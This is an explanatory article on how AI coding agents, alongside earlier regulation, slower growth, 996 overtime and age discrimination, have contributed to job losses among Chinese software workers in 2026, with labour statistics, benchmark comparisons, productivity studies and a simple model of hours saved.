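# AI-driven layoffs and job insecurity among Chinese software workers in 2026

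## China's software workers up to 2024: long hours, good pay and the first job cuts

In August 2026 several news agencies reported that programmers in China were losing their jobs, or expected to, because employers had turned to AI tools that write code. The Associated Press's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) begins with Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, then covers translation, short drama and food delivery. *AI disruption leaves China's software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026), the Indian agency IANS's summary of an article in Sri Lanka's *Daily Mirror*, is mostly about programmers at large internet companies, especially those in their thirties and forties.

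Much of what these reports describe began before the AI tools. Chinese software companies had long worked their staff very long hours, paid them well for it and preferred young employees. They began cutting jobs in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. These earlier conditions are the baseline for judging what AI added in 2026.

### How many people work in software

The yearly revenue of China's software industry rose from about 2.5 trillion yuan in 2012 to about 9.5 trillion in 2021, and its workforce grew from 4.7 million in 2013 to 8.09 million in 2021, according to *China's software industry accelerates innovation and resilience over past decade* (Yang, 2022).

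The 8.09 million figure, which came up again in the coverage of 2026, counts everyone on the payroll of the companies surveyed, not only programmers. CEIC's *China Electronic Mfg Industry*, a page from a commercial database of official statistics, lists it as the average number of employees over the year and credits the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工信部). A notice from the economic commission of the city of Chongqing, 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于做好全市2021年软件和信息技术服务业统计年报及2022年定期统计报表工作的通知* (2022), sets out which companies had to report. Companies generally had to do so if their main business brought in at least 20 million yuan a year and software made up at least 30% of that revenue. A lower threshold of 5 million yuan applied to chip designers and to makers of basic software, industrial software and a few other kinds. The total therefore includes receptionists at large software companies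 but leaves out programmers at banks, car makers and ten-person start-ups.

The ministry reports internet companies in a separate series, which complicates any account of Alibaba and ByteDance. 工信部's *2021年互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2022) puts internet companies' revenue at 1.55 trillion yuan in 2021. A large group with dozens of subsidiaries may well appear in both series, and the split is unclear.

Comparisons between years are also unreliable. 工信部's *前三季度我国软件业务收入同比增长20.5%* (2021) reports an average of 7.96 million employees for the first nine months of 2021, 7.3% more than a year earlier, while CEIC's yearly series rises 18%, from 6.87 million in 2020 to 8.09 million in 2021. Both use ministry data, so the difference most likely arose because the set of reporting companies changed between the two years. CEIC's series also ends in 2021, just as the job cuts were starting.

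IANS also mentions "more than seven million software engineers" but gives no source. Compared with the industry's 8.09 million employees, that would mean nearly nine in ten were engineers, which seems too high because software companies also employ sales, support and administrative staff. Counting engineers in other industries would explain some of the discrepancy. The figure may be an older total for all employees, mislabelled as engineers. 工信部's *1—7月我国软件业务收入同比增长21.4%* (2021) gives 7.67 million employees for January to July 2021. This explanation is a guess, and the figure is too doubtful to use.

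A ministry official announced the figure of 9.4 million developers at an open-source software conference in Wuhan in December 2024, according to a state television report by 孙, 魏 and colleagues (2024), *我国软件开发者数量突破940万!开源参与者增速全球最快*. The report does not define "developer". *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, from the programming-tools company JetBrains, estimates that there were 19.6 million professional developers worldwide in 2024, so the ministry's figure would put almost half of them in China. JetBrains' own estimate for China is 3.885 million, according to BestHub's *How Many Software Developers Are There in China*, a second-hand digest that attributes the gap to different definitions. That seems right, because a count that includes students, hobbyists and registered users of code-sharing sites will be far higher than a count of people who program for a living, and an open-source conference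 is a natural place to use the broader count. In any case, the difference between 8.09 million and 9.4 million should not be treated as growth.

### What they earned

The most commonly cited figure for pay in 2024 is 15,302 yuan a month, or about $2,100. *程序员，“慢性死亡* (2026), a feature in 中国新闻周刊 (*China Newsweek*), attributes both this figure and the count of 9.4 million developers to the ministry. The television report of the ministry's announcement gives the number of developers but not their pay, so the attribution of the pay figure is hard to check.

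The mean of 15,302 yuan a month is still plausible. *The 2024 China Developer Survey Report is here!* (Tu and Zheng, 2024) summarises a questionnaire that CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, put out in March 2024. About 30% of respondents earned 8,000 yuan a month or less, 36% earned between 8,001 and 17,000, and 34% earned more. If salaries in the middle band are spread evenly, the median is about 13,000 yuan. Some very high earners would pull the mean above that, so 15,302 is roughly what one would expect. The sample was young (72% were under 30), so the survey may understate what experienced staff earned.

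A monthly wage of 15,302 yuan comes to about 184,000 yuan a year. The average annual wage in 2024 was 124,110 yuan in "non-private" urban workplaces, which are roughly the state sector plus larger and foreign-owned companies, and 69,476 yuan in private ones, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Persons Employed in Urban Units in 2024*. University graduates of 2023 earned an average of 6,050 yuan a month, and only 7% made more than 10,000, according to a survey by the research firm Mycos, reported in Lin (2024), *China College Graduate Earnings Inch Up 1%, Report Reveals*.

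*稳就业｜AI时代，程序员转型进行时* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), gives higher figures. It puts average pay for software and algorithm posts in new technical fields at 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times the pay for a traditional programmer's post, which implies about 285,000 yuan for the traditional post. These are averages across posts, probably advertised ones, rather than across people at work, so the gap between 184,000 and 285,000 yuan is not evidence of a pay rise.

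Pay on this scale made programming a fairly open way into the middle class. *China Newsweek* describes switching to code, which Chinese students call *zhuanma* (转码), as a common move for science and engineering graduates, including those whose university or subject would otherwise have limited their prospects. The magazine adds that they wanted to earn while they still had the stamina. At the upper end, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance recruited from the leading universities, and people saw an offer from one of them as a ticket to prosperity, according to IANS's *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Families took on school costs and mortgages to match, and although a mortgage could run for thirty years, many programmers doubted that their careers would last fifteen.

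Software pay was high, partly because of long hours, but even in the boom it was not rising especially fast. In the first nine months of 2021 the industry's total wage bill grew by 10.3% and its staff by 7.3%, on the ministry's figures, so pay per employee rose by less than 3%. The average wage in non-private urban workplaces rose by 9.7% that year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Average Annual Wage of Persons Employed in Urban Non-private Units* (2022). The comparison is rough, because the two surveys cover different employers and many of the software industry's new hires were presumably juniors.

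### 996 and the law

The long hours were known as 996, meaning 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week. That is 72 hours at the office, or about 60 excluding two hours a day for meals. Some employers announced the schedule openly, as the Hangzhou e-commerce company Youzan did in January 2019. More often it was an unwritten habit, which managers could enforce by setting release dates that no team could meet in a forty-hour week. The company paid for dinner and a taxi home only for those who stayed late enough. The yearly bonus could be worth several months' salary and depended on how a manager ranked each person against colleagues, so leaving at six was risky. A milder variant, the "big and small weeks", alternated six-day weeks with five-day ones.

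Long hours and high pay went together. In the CSDN survey, developers who worked between 72 and 84 hours a week were the most likely to earn more than 17,000 yuan a month, and 70% of them did. This must be partly because the biggest companies paid more and expected longer hours. The pay looks less generous by the hour. A monthly salary of 15,302 yuan is about 88 yuan an hour for a 40-hour week and about 49 yuan for a 72-hour week.

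996 was never lawful as a regular schedule. Chinese law sets a normal week of 40 hours and allows at most 36 hours of overtime a month, paid at one and a half times the normal rate or more. Even if 996 is counted leniently as 60 hours a week, an employee uses up the month's overtime allowance in less than two weeks.

In March 2019 an anonymous programmer opened a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The name meant that people who work 996 end up in intensive care. Visitors added employers to a blacklist, with evidence of their hours, and more than 200,000 users bookmarked the page within a few weeks. Supporters also drafted a software licence that barred companies in breach of labour law from using their code. Several Chinese web browsers blocked the page, but it stayed up because GitHub belonged to Microsoft and Chinese companies needed the site for their daily work. Jack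 Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, called the chance to work 996 a blessing. State newspapers criticised forced overtime, but no large employer seems to have dropped the practice that year.

The clearest official position came on 26 August 2021, when the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten model cases on overtime. In one, a courier company had hired a man surnamed Zhang at 8,000 yuan a month, under rules that set his hours at 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. After two months he refused to work overtime, and the company dismissed him for failing his probation. Arbitrators awarded him 8,000 yuan. According to the published commentary, the company's rule broke the legal limit on overtime and was void, so his refusal could not count against him.

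The model cases did not create a new ban on 996, though people often describe them that way. The limit on working hours had been in the Labour Law since 1995, and model cases guide judges and arbitrators without binding them. Employees had lacked enforcement of the limit, and they still had to bring a claim themselves, with proof of their hours, against a company that could give them a bad reference. But publishing the cases did take away the employer's defence that everybody in the industry worked this way.

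Working practices changed somewhat, starting before the court spoke. Kuaishou, a short-video company, dropped its big and small weeks in July 2021, and ByteDance did so in August. About a third of ByteDance's staff had opposed the change in an internal poll, since Sunday work earned double pay and many had come to count on it. That October, thousands of technology workers entered their actual hours in a public spreadsheet, and long weekdays were still common among them. In May 2024 Baidu's head of public relations, Qu Jing, lost her job after an outcry over videos in which she defended being hard on staff and expecting them to be available at all times, a sign that attitudes had changed. But in the CSDN survey that March, a distinct group of developers still worked 72 hours a week or more. It seems that the official six-day week declined at the best-known companies much more than the twelve-hour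 day did.

### The age-35 threshold

Chinese technology companies widely avoid hiring people over about 35 and often let staff go at around that age. No law sets this age-35 threshold, but the civil service long applied the same limit to most applicants, which made it somewhat more respectable. The employment statutes forbid discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex and religion but do not cover age, so an employer could advertise for applicants "under 35" with little legal risk.

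Cost is the most obvious reason for replacing older employees. In the CSDN survey, 15% of developers with less than a year of experience earned over 17,000 yuan a month, compared with over 60% of those with eleven years or more. If a manager believes that a recent graduate can do most of the same work, replacing the older employee is an obvious way to save money. Severance pay rises with years of service, which should protect older employees, but it is paid only once. If an employee with ten years' service receives ten months' salary, the employer recovers the money in twenty months by hiring a replacement at half the salary. Labour law also entitles employees to a contract without an end date, in most cases after two fixed-term contracts or ten years, so a cautious employer will want to decide before then whether to keep them.

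The 996 schedule made the age threshold harsher, because a company that pays for hours as much as skill will prefer employees without small children. Programming frameworks also change quickly, so ten years of experience may be worth less than it would be in a field such as structural engineering. Programmers traditionally avoided these problems by moving into management. In the CSDN survey, 58% of developers wanted to become managers within five years, but only a fast-growing company can promote that many. When growth stopped, many programmers in their thirties remained expensive to employ and had no management job to move into. In 2024 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former employees, reported that Kuaishou ran an internal programme called Limestone to shed workers in their mid-thirties.

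It is harder to tell how strict the threshold is in practice. The fact that 72% of the CSDN respondents were under 30 does not show that older workers are pushed out, because an occupation that has expanded for a decade by hiring graduates will be young anyway. Tu and Zheng also found that developers over 40 had become noticeably more common than in earlier years, and 44% of respondents meant to stay in technical work until they retired. The threshold is therefore a strong tendency with many exceptions. Because of it, one would expect people over 35 to fare worst in a wave of layoffs in this industry, almost whatever the cause.

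### Why companies cut jobs from 2021 to 2024

The first job cuts followed tighter regulation. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. That July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it had listed in New York, and stopped approving new video games for about nine months. Large platforms had been growing by subsidising new lines of business and buying smaller firms, and had hired staff for businesses that did not yet make money. Once regulators began scrutinising this kind of expansion, many of those businesses lost their purpose, and the teams that had built them were the first to lose their jobs.

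Private tutoring fared worst. In July 2021 the government barred companies from teaching school subjects for profit. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people that year, by its founder's account. Most tutoring staff were teachers and salespeople, but online tutoring had also employed many programmers, including at ByteDance. The ban also hurt internet companies outside tutoring, because tutoring firms had been heavy buyers of online advertising.

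Growth slowed at the same time. Software revenue rose 17.7% in 2021, according to Xinhua's *China's software sector revenue, profit grow in 2021* (2022). In January and February 2022, revenue was up 11.6% from a year earlier and profits were down 7.6%, according to 工信部's *1—2月份我国软件业务收入同比增长11.6%* (2022). Xinhua's *China's software industry reports robust expansion in 2022* (2023) reports that over the whole of 2022, a year of long lockdowns, revenue grew by 11.2% and profits by 5.7%. The industry was hardly in crisis, but companies had hired expecting 20% growth. These are also industry averages, and internet platforms were hit harder than firms selling software to factories and government offices.

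An early sign of this appeared in internet companies' figures for 2021. Their revenue rose by 21.2% that year, but their spending on research and development, which pays many of the programmers, rose by only 5%. Operating costs rose by 16.1%, compared with between 2% and 3% the year before. Research spending is not a direct measure of headcount, but these companies were already holding back on development in a year of fast growth, when no AI tool could have taken over the work.

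Venture capital investment also fell sharply. After the Didi affair, companies holding data on more than a million users needed a security review before they could list abroad, and foreign funds lost their usual way of cashing out. This left programmers at large companies with fewer alternatives. Someone who left Alibaba in 2019 could join a newly funded start-up, but by 2023 there were far fewer of them.

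From 2022, the large companies adopted a policy with the slogan "cut costs and raise efficiency" (降本增效). They closed loss-making units, reduced middle management and left vacancies unfilled. Alibaba reported about 50,000 fewer employees in March 2024 than two years earlier, though sales of subsidiaries also affect such totals.

Job cuts at a profitable company are not, on their own, a sign that AI is the cause. Alibaba and Tencent were making large profits when they shed staff in 2022 and 2023, and the software industry's total profits were rising. IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026), again relaying the *Daily Mirror*, says that companies used to cut staff to survive and now do it to optimise, while their profits grow. The earlier motive fits the tutoring firms, but not Alibaba or Tencent. The older pressures also remain. In the first ten months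 of 2026 software revenue grew by 8.1% but profits by only 0.9%, according to ministry data reported in 郭's *前十月我国软件业务收入超13万亿元* (2026). A company in that position has reason to trim its payroll whether or not its programmers use AI.

By early 2024 the labour market had worsened for most programmers. The share of CSDN respondents who had received a pay rise in the past year fell from 62% in 2022 to 51% in 2023 and 49% in 2024, and one in ten had taken a cut. Tu and Zheng also cite the recruitment platform Maimai, which counted nearly two job-seekers for every vacancy in China's "new economy" industries. Yet the share of programmers earning more than 17,000 yuan a month rose from 27.7% to 34% in a single year, which Tu and Zheng attribute partly to demand for people who could build AI.

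## AI coding tools and the work they take over, 2023 to 2026

AI coding tools reached Chinese software companies when those companies were already cutting staff. From 2023, programmers used coding assistants, which help them write code faster by suggesting or completing it as they type. Coding agents followed in 2025. An agent takes a whole task, edits the files, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes with little human help. This matters for jobs because an agent can do small tasks that a manager would once have given to a junior colleague.

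### How an agent differs from an assistant

Both run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. An assistant calls the model once per suggestion. When the programmer types half a line, the editor sends the nearby code to the model, which returns a likely continuation. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. According to Tencent Cloud's *Product Strengths*, the plug-in version of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding tool, works in roughly this way, proposing completions based on the code visible in the editor window, and the programmer can also ask it technical questions. The programmer still decides which file to open, what belongs in it and whether the result works.

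An agent calls the same kind of model in a loop. A control program, which developers call a harness, gives the model the task and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the code, opening a file, changing some lines or running a command. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks the next one. If a test fails, the result includes the error message, and the model tries to fix the error in its next edit. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or when the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

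A coding agent usually takes dozens of steps to finish one task. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 24 steps and about nine minutes per task on the coding-agent leaderboard run by Kotlin, a programming language used mainly for Android apps. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 57 steps in the same time.

Many agents also draw up a plan before they edit anything. CodeBuddy's Plan mode breaks a request into business modules, then technical functions, then code files, according to *2025:当代码遇见智能* (二一年冬末, 2026), a user's article on Tencent's developer site. For a five-in-a-row game with user accounts, for example, it plans a user module with login and registration screens and the code that checks who is logged in. A programmer can quickly correct the plan before any code depends on it.

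### One feature from request to release

If the manager of an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order within 30 minutes, a programmer working by hand might need two or three days to add the feature. The table shows how the work is divided when the programmer uses an agent.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the request | Lists open questions | Decides whether the customer gets a used voucher back, and what happens if the warehouse has already packed the order |
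| Finding the relevant code | Searches the codebase for orders, payments and stock | Supplies what the code does not show, such as a rule agreed with the payment provider |
| Planning | Proposes which files to change | Corrects or approves the plan |
| Writing | Adds a database field, the server code and a button on the page | Very little |
| Testing | Writes new tests, runs them with the old ones, repairs failures | Checks that the tests cover the cases that matter |
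| Review | Can check the changes with a second model | Reads the changes and takes responsibility for accepting them |
| Release | Runs the release scripts | Chooses the moment, watches for complaints, answers for a wrong refund |

With an assistant, the programmer still does every step and gets help mainly with writing and testing the code. With an agent, the programmer spends most of their time on the first and last steps, which is also where the expensive mistakes happen. For example, a customer might cancel in the same second as the warehouse prints the shipping label, and the shop refunds the order but sends it anyway. The tests would all pass if neither the agent nor the programmer had thought to write one for that case.

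The tasks in the middle rows now take minutes. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test agents on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for web applications, with three attempts at each. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%), with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a cost of about $1.20 per run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 90%. Two other Chinese models had lower success rates in the August round, GLM 5.3 with 79% and DeepSeek V4 Flash with 65% (Ruby on Rails, 2026).

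### The tools Chinese companies use

The large internet companies built their own tools. ByteDance has Trae, a code editor with a built-in agent. At the end of 2025, Trae had more than 6 million users worldwide, about 1.6 million of them active each month, according to Cinda Securities (2026), which gives no separate figure for China. Alibaba offers an assistant called Tongyi Lingma and, since August 2025, Qoder, an editor designed around agents. Tencent added an agent named Craft to its code assistant, CodeBuddy, in April 2025. GMT8 Press' *85% of Tencent programmers use the code assistant CodeBuddy* (2025) describes this as a step from completing code to developing independently.

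Ida, a mobile engineer, describes an everyday use of the AI coding tool Trae in *释放重复工时,用 TRAE 打造个性化智能编程工作流*. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, logs what its code does so that engineers can reconstruct what happened when a user reports a fault. Programmers have to write log statements at every important point and every error exit. Ida described the task to Trae once, had the model expand the description into fuller instructions, saved these as a reusable agent and ran it on old code. Writing log statements is dull, takes little judgement and used to fill a fair part of a junior programmer's week.

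By August 2026 ByteDance no longer treated coding as a separate product line. It launched an office product called Doubao Work and planned to move the Trae team into the Doubao organisation, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. The company told Caixin that existing users would keep their rights and services (*ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026).

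The editors run on AI models, and Chinese companies have a wide choice of domestic ones: Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Their developers have published many of these as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A bank that is not allowed to send its source code to an outside service can therefore still run an agent on its own machines. Foreign companies use these models too. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the American firm built its coding model SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further.

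Foreign models are harder to get. OpenAI stopped serving software developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. Some programmers reach these models through intermediaries, but a large employer can hardly rely on that access for routine work.

### How much of the code AI writes

Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in April 2024 that AI wrote 27% of the company's new code. By January 2026, top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were putting the figure at 100% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). One team automated 80% of its coding work, according to an article on Tencent's developer site.

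AI's share of the code can be much larger than the share of labour it saves. Suppose AI writes all of a team's code, and instructing the agent and checking its output takes half as long as writing the code used to. If coding previously took up 40% of the week, the team saves 20% of its hours.

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much work AI tools take over. Models produce a lot of routine code easily, and a line may still count even if a person deletes it the next day. But a hard bug can take two days to find, and fixing it may change only one line.

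Tencent's own figures are a little more useful because they cover time saved as well as the number of users. *China's Tencent Mulls Workflow Changes As 85% of Its Programmers Use CodeBuddy* (Zheng, 2025) gives the share of programmers using the tool in May 2025 as 85%. Tencent also reported that CodeBuddy cut coding time by 40%, though this figure leaves out the rest of a programmer's work. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, told Zheng that assistants clearly helped individuals but that "the ultimate goal is organizational efficiency", and the company was considering changes to its workflow for that reason.

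二一年冬末 claims that CodeBuddy made the team 40% more efficient and cut the time from request to delivery from two weeks to three days. Both figures could be true despite the gap between them, because a request spends much of those two weeks waiting for somebody to pick it up. Only the efficiency figure is relevant to how many people the team needs.

### What agents could and could not do in late 2026

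Older coding benchmarks checked whether a change passed a set of tests, which turned out to be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark used in the study "flawed".

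FrontierCode, which Cognition introduced in June 2026, grades code on what maintainers care about. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires adding a function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the change failed because if someone later redirected warnings to a different place, only the first line of that warning would go there.

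Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the difficulty in October. Agents now have to infer more from vague instructions, such as by fixing the same bug in a second place the request does not mention. A solution that breaks a mandatory condition scores zero and other solutions get a weighted score, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the overall score. The table shows these scores beside the Kotlin results and gives the cost of a Kotlin task in the last column.

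| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Kotlin tasks solved | Cost per Kotlin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | 54.6% | 45.5% | 75.3% | $0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 53.3% | 42.8% | 70.7% | $3.13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 43.9% | 19.3% | 67.7% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 44.2% | 17.7% | 66.7% | $1.75 |

Anthropic reported 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

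The two Chinese models are within nine points of Opus 5.5 on the Kotlin tasks but more than 26 points behind it on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition says its benchmark is hard because models follow detailed specifications well but struggle with unstated requirements. That can't fully explain the Chinese models' results, because Kimi K3 scored 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4, against 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and Cognition itself cites Terminal-Bench as an example of fully specified tasks. The Chinese models seem to fall behind on hard tasks in general. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but its own SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, which makes the benchmark look less like advertising.

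Other tests fit this reading. *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), by the blog AkitaOnRails, reports that Kimi K3 scored 95 points in the blog's build test in August 2026, one fewer than the leader. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software benchmark, which it can't have seen in training.

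Much of commercial programming is ordinary web and app work, which Chinese coding agents handle about as well as the best foreign ones, sometimes at a tenth of the price. On large or loosely described changes, an agent running on a Chinese model will need much more supervision.

### Whether programmers actually work faster

In the most quoted experiment, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025, and they brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The developers' misjudgment is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains, including those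 from China.

The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mostly used an editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. They also knew their projects so well that a tool could add little.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but later concluded that it could not trust the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these were presumably the people who gained most from it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. It also could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues think it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they do not have a reliable estimate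 of the speedup. Some posts nevertheless reported the update as showing an 18% productivity gain, a reading that Bowley (2026) rejects in *METR's developer productivity research*.

A newer design avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on a task with a single number to improve, which suits agents very well. It still suggests that any measurement of AI's effect on programming will be out of date within months.

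The best evidence on whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Assistants raised the number of lines of code by 12%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Agents raised the number of lines by 30%, but the number of completed tasks and projects hardly changed after firms adopted them, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%.

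They found much of the missing output in code review, where agents had shifted the backlog that used to build up in writing code. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised experiment. The usage data cover GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so the results provide little direct evidence about companies that use Trae or CodeBuddy. No comparable study of Chinese firms seems to exist.

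### From faster coding to fewer programmers

How much faster coding reduces the need for staff depends on how much of the job is coding. Let *s* be the share of working time that goes into coding, and let coding become *k* times faster. The time per unit of output was 1 before. Now it is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

Suppose coding takes 40% of a team's hours and AI tools make it three times as fast. Coding then takes about 13% of the original hours, while the work that has not changed, such as meetings, requirements and review, still takes 60%. The same output needs 27% fewer hours in total, so 22 people can do what 30 did. To keep all 30 busy, demand for the team's software has to grow by about 36%.

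As *k* grows, the term *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, but the first term stays the same. Output per hour can therefore never rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), however good the tool. With *s* = 0.4, the limit is 1.67. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to the speed of parallel computers. Dubach uses it in the same way and puts coding at 25 to 35% of software development.

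The table shows the percentage of hours saved for three values of *s*. The first results column uses Tencent's figure of 40% less coding time, which makes coding 1.67 times as fast.

| Coding share *s* | *k* = 1.67 (Tencent's figure) | *k* = 3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 40% | 60% |

The formula can be used to check large claims. Yu Yang, who runs the training company Chuanzhi Education, told 中国新闻周刊 that one person with AI can do the work of two or three. If AI only speeds up coding, coding must make up at least half of a person's job for output to double and at least two-thirds for it to triple, even if the tool is infinitely fast. Coding may take up that much of the job for a junior who mostly carries out other people's designs. For a whole department, Yu's claim could only be true if AI also speeds up much of the other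 work. Yu sells courses in AI skills, so he has some incentive to overstate its effect.

If the 30% increase in code in Chen and Stratton's results means that coding became 1.3 times faster, then by the same formula output should rise by only 7 to 10% for coding shares between 0.3 and 0.4, which is within the range they could not rule out. They found no significant effect on jobs either, and could exclude a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment. The estimate for engineers alone was much less precise. It left open a fall of up to 13.8%, and the formula would predict 7 to 9%. Their study is therefore consistent with a modest loss of engineering jobs, but gives no evidence for one.

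In practice *s* and *k* are not fixed, and checking the agent's code adds work. If that takes a tenth of the old working time, the saving in the first example drops from 27% to 17%. Agents that can also write tests, draft designs and search old documents increase the saving, because they speed up tasks that earlier tools left unchanged. In September 2026 a ministry official, Wang Weiwei, described coding tools as covering the whole process from requirements analysis to testing and operations (每日经济新闻, *软件产业迎利好！*, 2026). To the extent that this is true, the effective *s* is much higher than the share of time that programmers used to spend writing code.

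The cost of the tools matters more in China than in California because wages are lower. IDC, a market research company, estimates that an engineer's heavy use of AI can cost more than $100,000 a year, and that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much as foreign ones. The same use of a Chinese model would then cost $10,000 to $17,000. At the average Chinese programmer's 2024 wage of about $25,000 a year, a 27% saving in hours is worth less than $7,000, so heavy use would lose the employer money unless it brought in new business. Light use, such as twenty Kotlin tasks every working day at DeepSeek's 8 cents per task, would cost about $400 a year.

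Employers decide how to use the saved hours. If a 996 team kept all its members and used the whole 27% to go home earlier, it would work 44 hours a week instead of 60. A company could also keep the 60-hour week and have the team build about 36% more. At its 2026 growth rate of 8.1%, China's software revenue would take about four years to grow by that much. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much software customers want, especially if cheaper development pushes prices down. But if coding became three times faster within a year or two, demand would probably not keep up, and companies already cutting their payrolls would be unlikely to shorten hours instead.

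### The skills that lose and gain weight

AI coding tools save some members of a team more time than others. At the press conference for the industry ministry's "AI + software" plan on 11 September 2026, Lü Weifeng, secretary-general of the China Software Industry Association, said that the ability simply to write code counts for less and that repetitive coding is gradually passing to the tools (Xinhua, *担忧AI替代程序员 这份实施方案有回应*, 2026). He said that understanding requirements, designing a system's architecture, connecting it to other systems, and controlling quality and security now count for more, and that telling an agent precisely what to build and judging the result have become basic skills.

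This matches the review bottleneck and the FrontierCode results fairly well. Agents are weakest where nobody has specified what the software should do, and their output still needs checking. It also agrees with an official research institute's view of the tools. In Yicai's *促进软件产业就业友好发展* (2026), the institute's vice-president, Zhu Min, called AI programming the most mature way to combine AI with software and said it was moving from code completion to agents.

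The boundaries between jobs are also shifting. Companies used to employ separate people for the front end (what the user sees), the back end (what runs on the server), testing and operations, because each needed its own languages and tools. An agent can write code for all of them. In the cancellation example, one person can now oversee the button, the server code and the tests without waiting for colleagues on other teams. Companies have begun to merge or abolish such posts, according to China Newsweek. This also reduces the time spent on handovers and meetings between specialists, which the formula treats as unchanged. Testers may be the most exposed, because an agent writes and runs routine tests as part of its loop.

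Lü also mentioned new roles in agent development, in running models, and in forward-deployed engineering, where engineers work at a customer's site and adapt the software to its business. People who know both software and a particular industry are in short supply. But he warned that the new jobs do not replace the old ones one for one, and that for a while basic jobs may be under pressure while broadly skilled people are scarce.

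The skills needed for the new roles keep changing, and Yu's company revises its AI courses four times a year. He told China Newsweek that in 2025 a person who could adapt a model or build a simple agent found work easily. A year later, employers also wanted knowledge of the product and of the situation in which customers would use it.

In theory this should help older programmers, though it may not protect their jobs. A 40-year-old who has watched several systems fail is likely to be better at architecture and review than a recent graduate, whose main advantage, many hours of fast coding at a low wage, is what agents supply most cheaply. But a company that needs fewer reviewers than it once needed coders can keep a handful of its best senior people and let the rest go, as the age-35 threshold has already made it used to doing.

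## The national drive to spread AI, 2025 to mid-2026

Chinese employers had their own reasons to try coding agents, and from August 2025 the central government also encouraged them to. Its AI Plus policy covers almost the whole economy, from crop breeding to elderly care. News reports on the 2026 layoffs often cite the policy as a partial cause. Whether it contributed depends on what the government asked for and how those requests reached companies.

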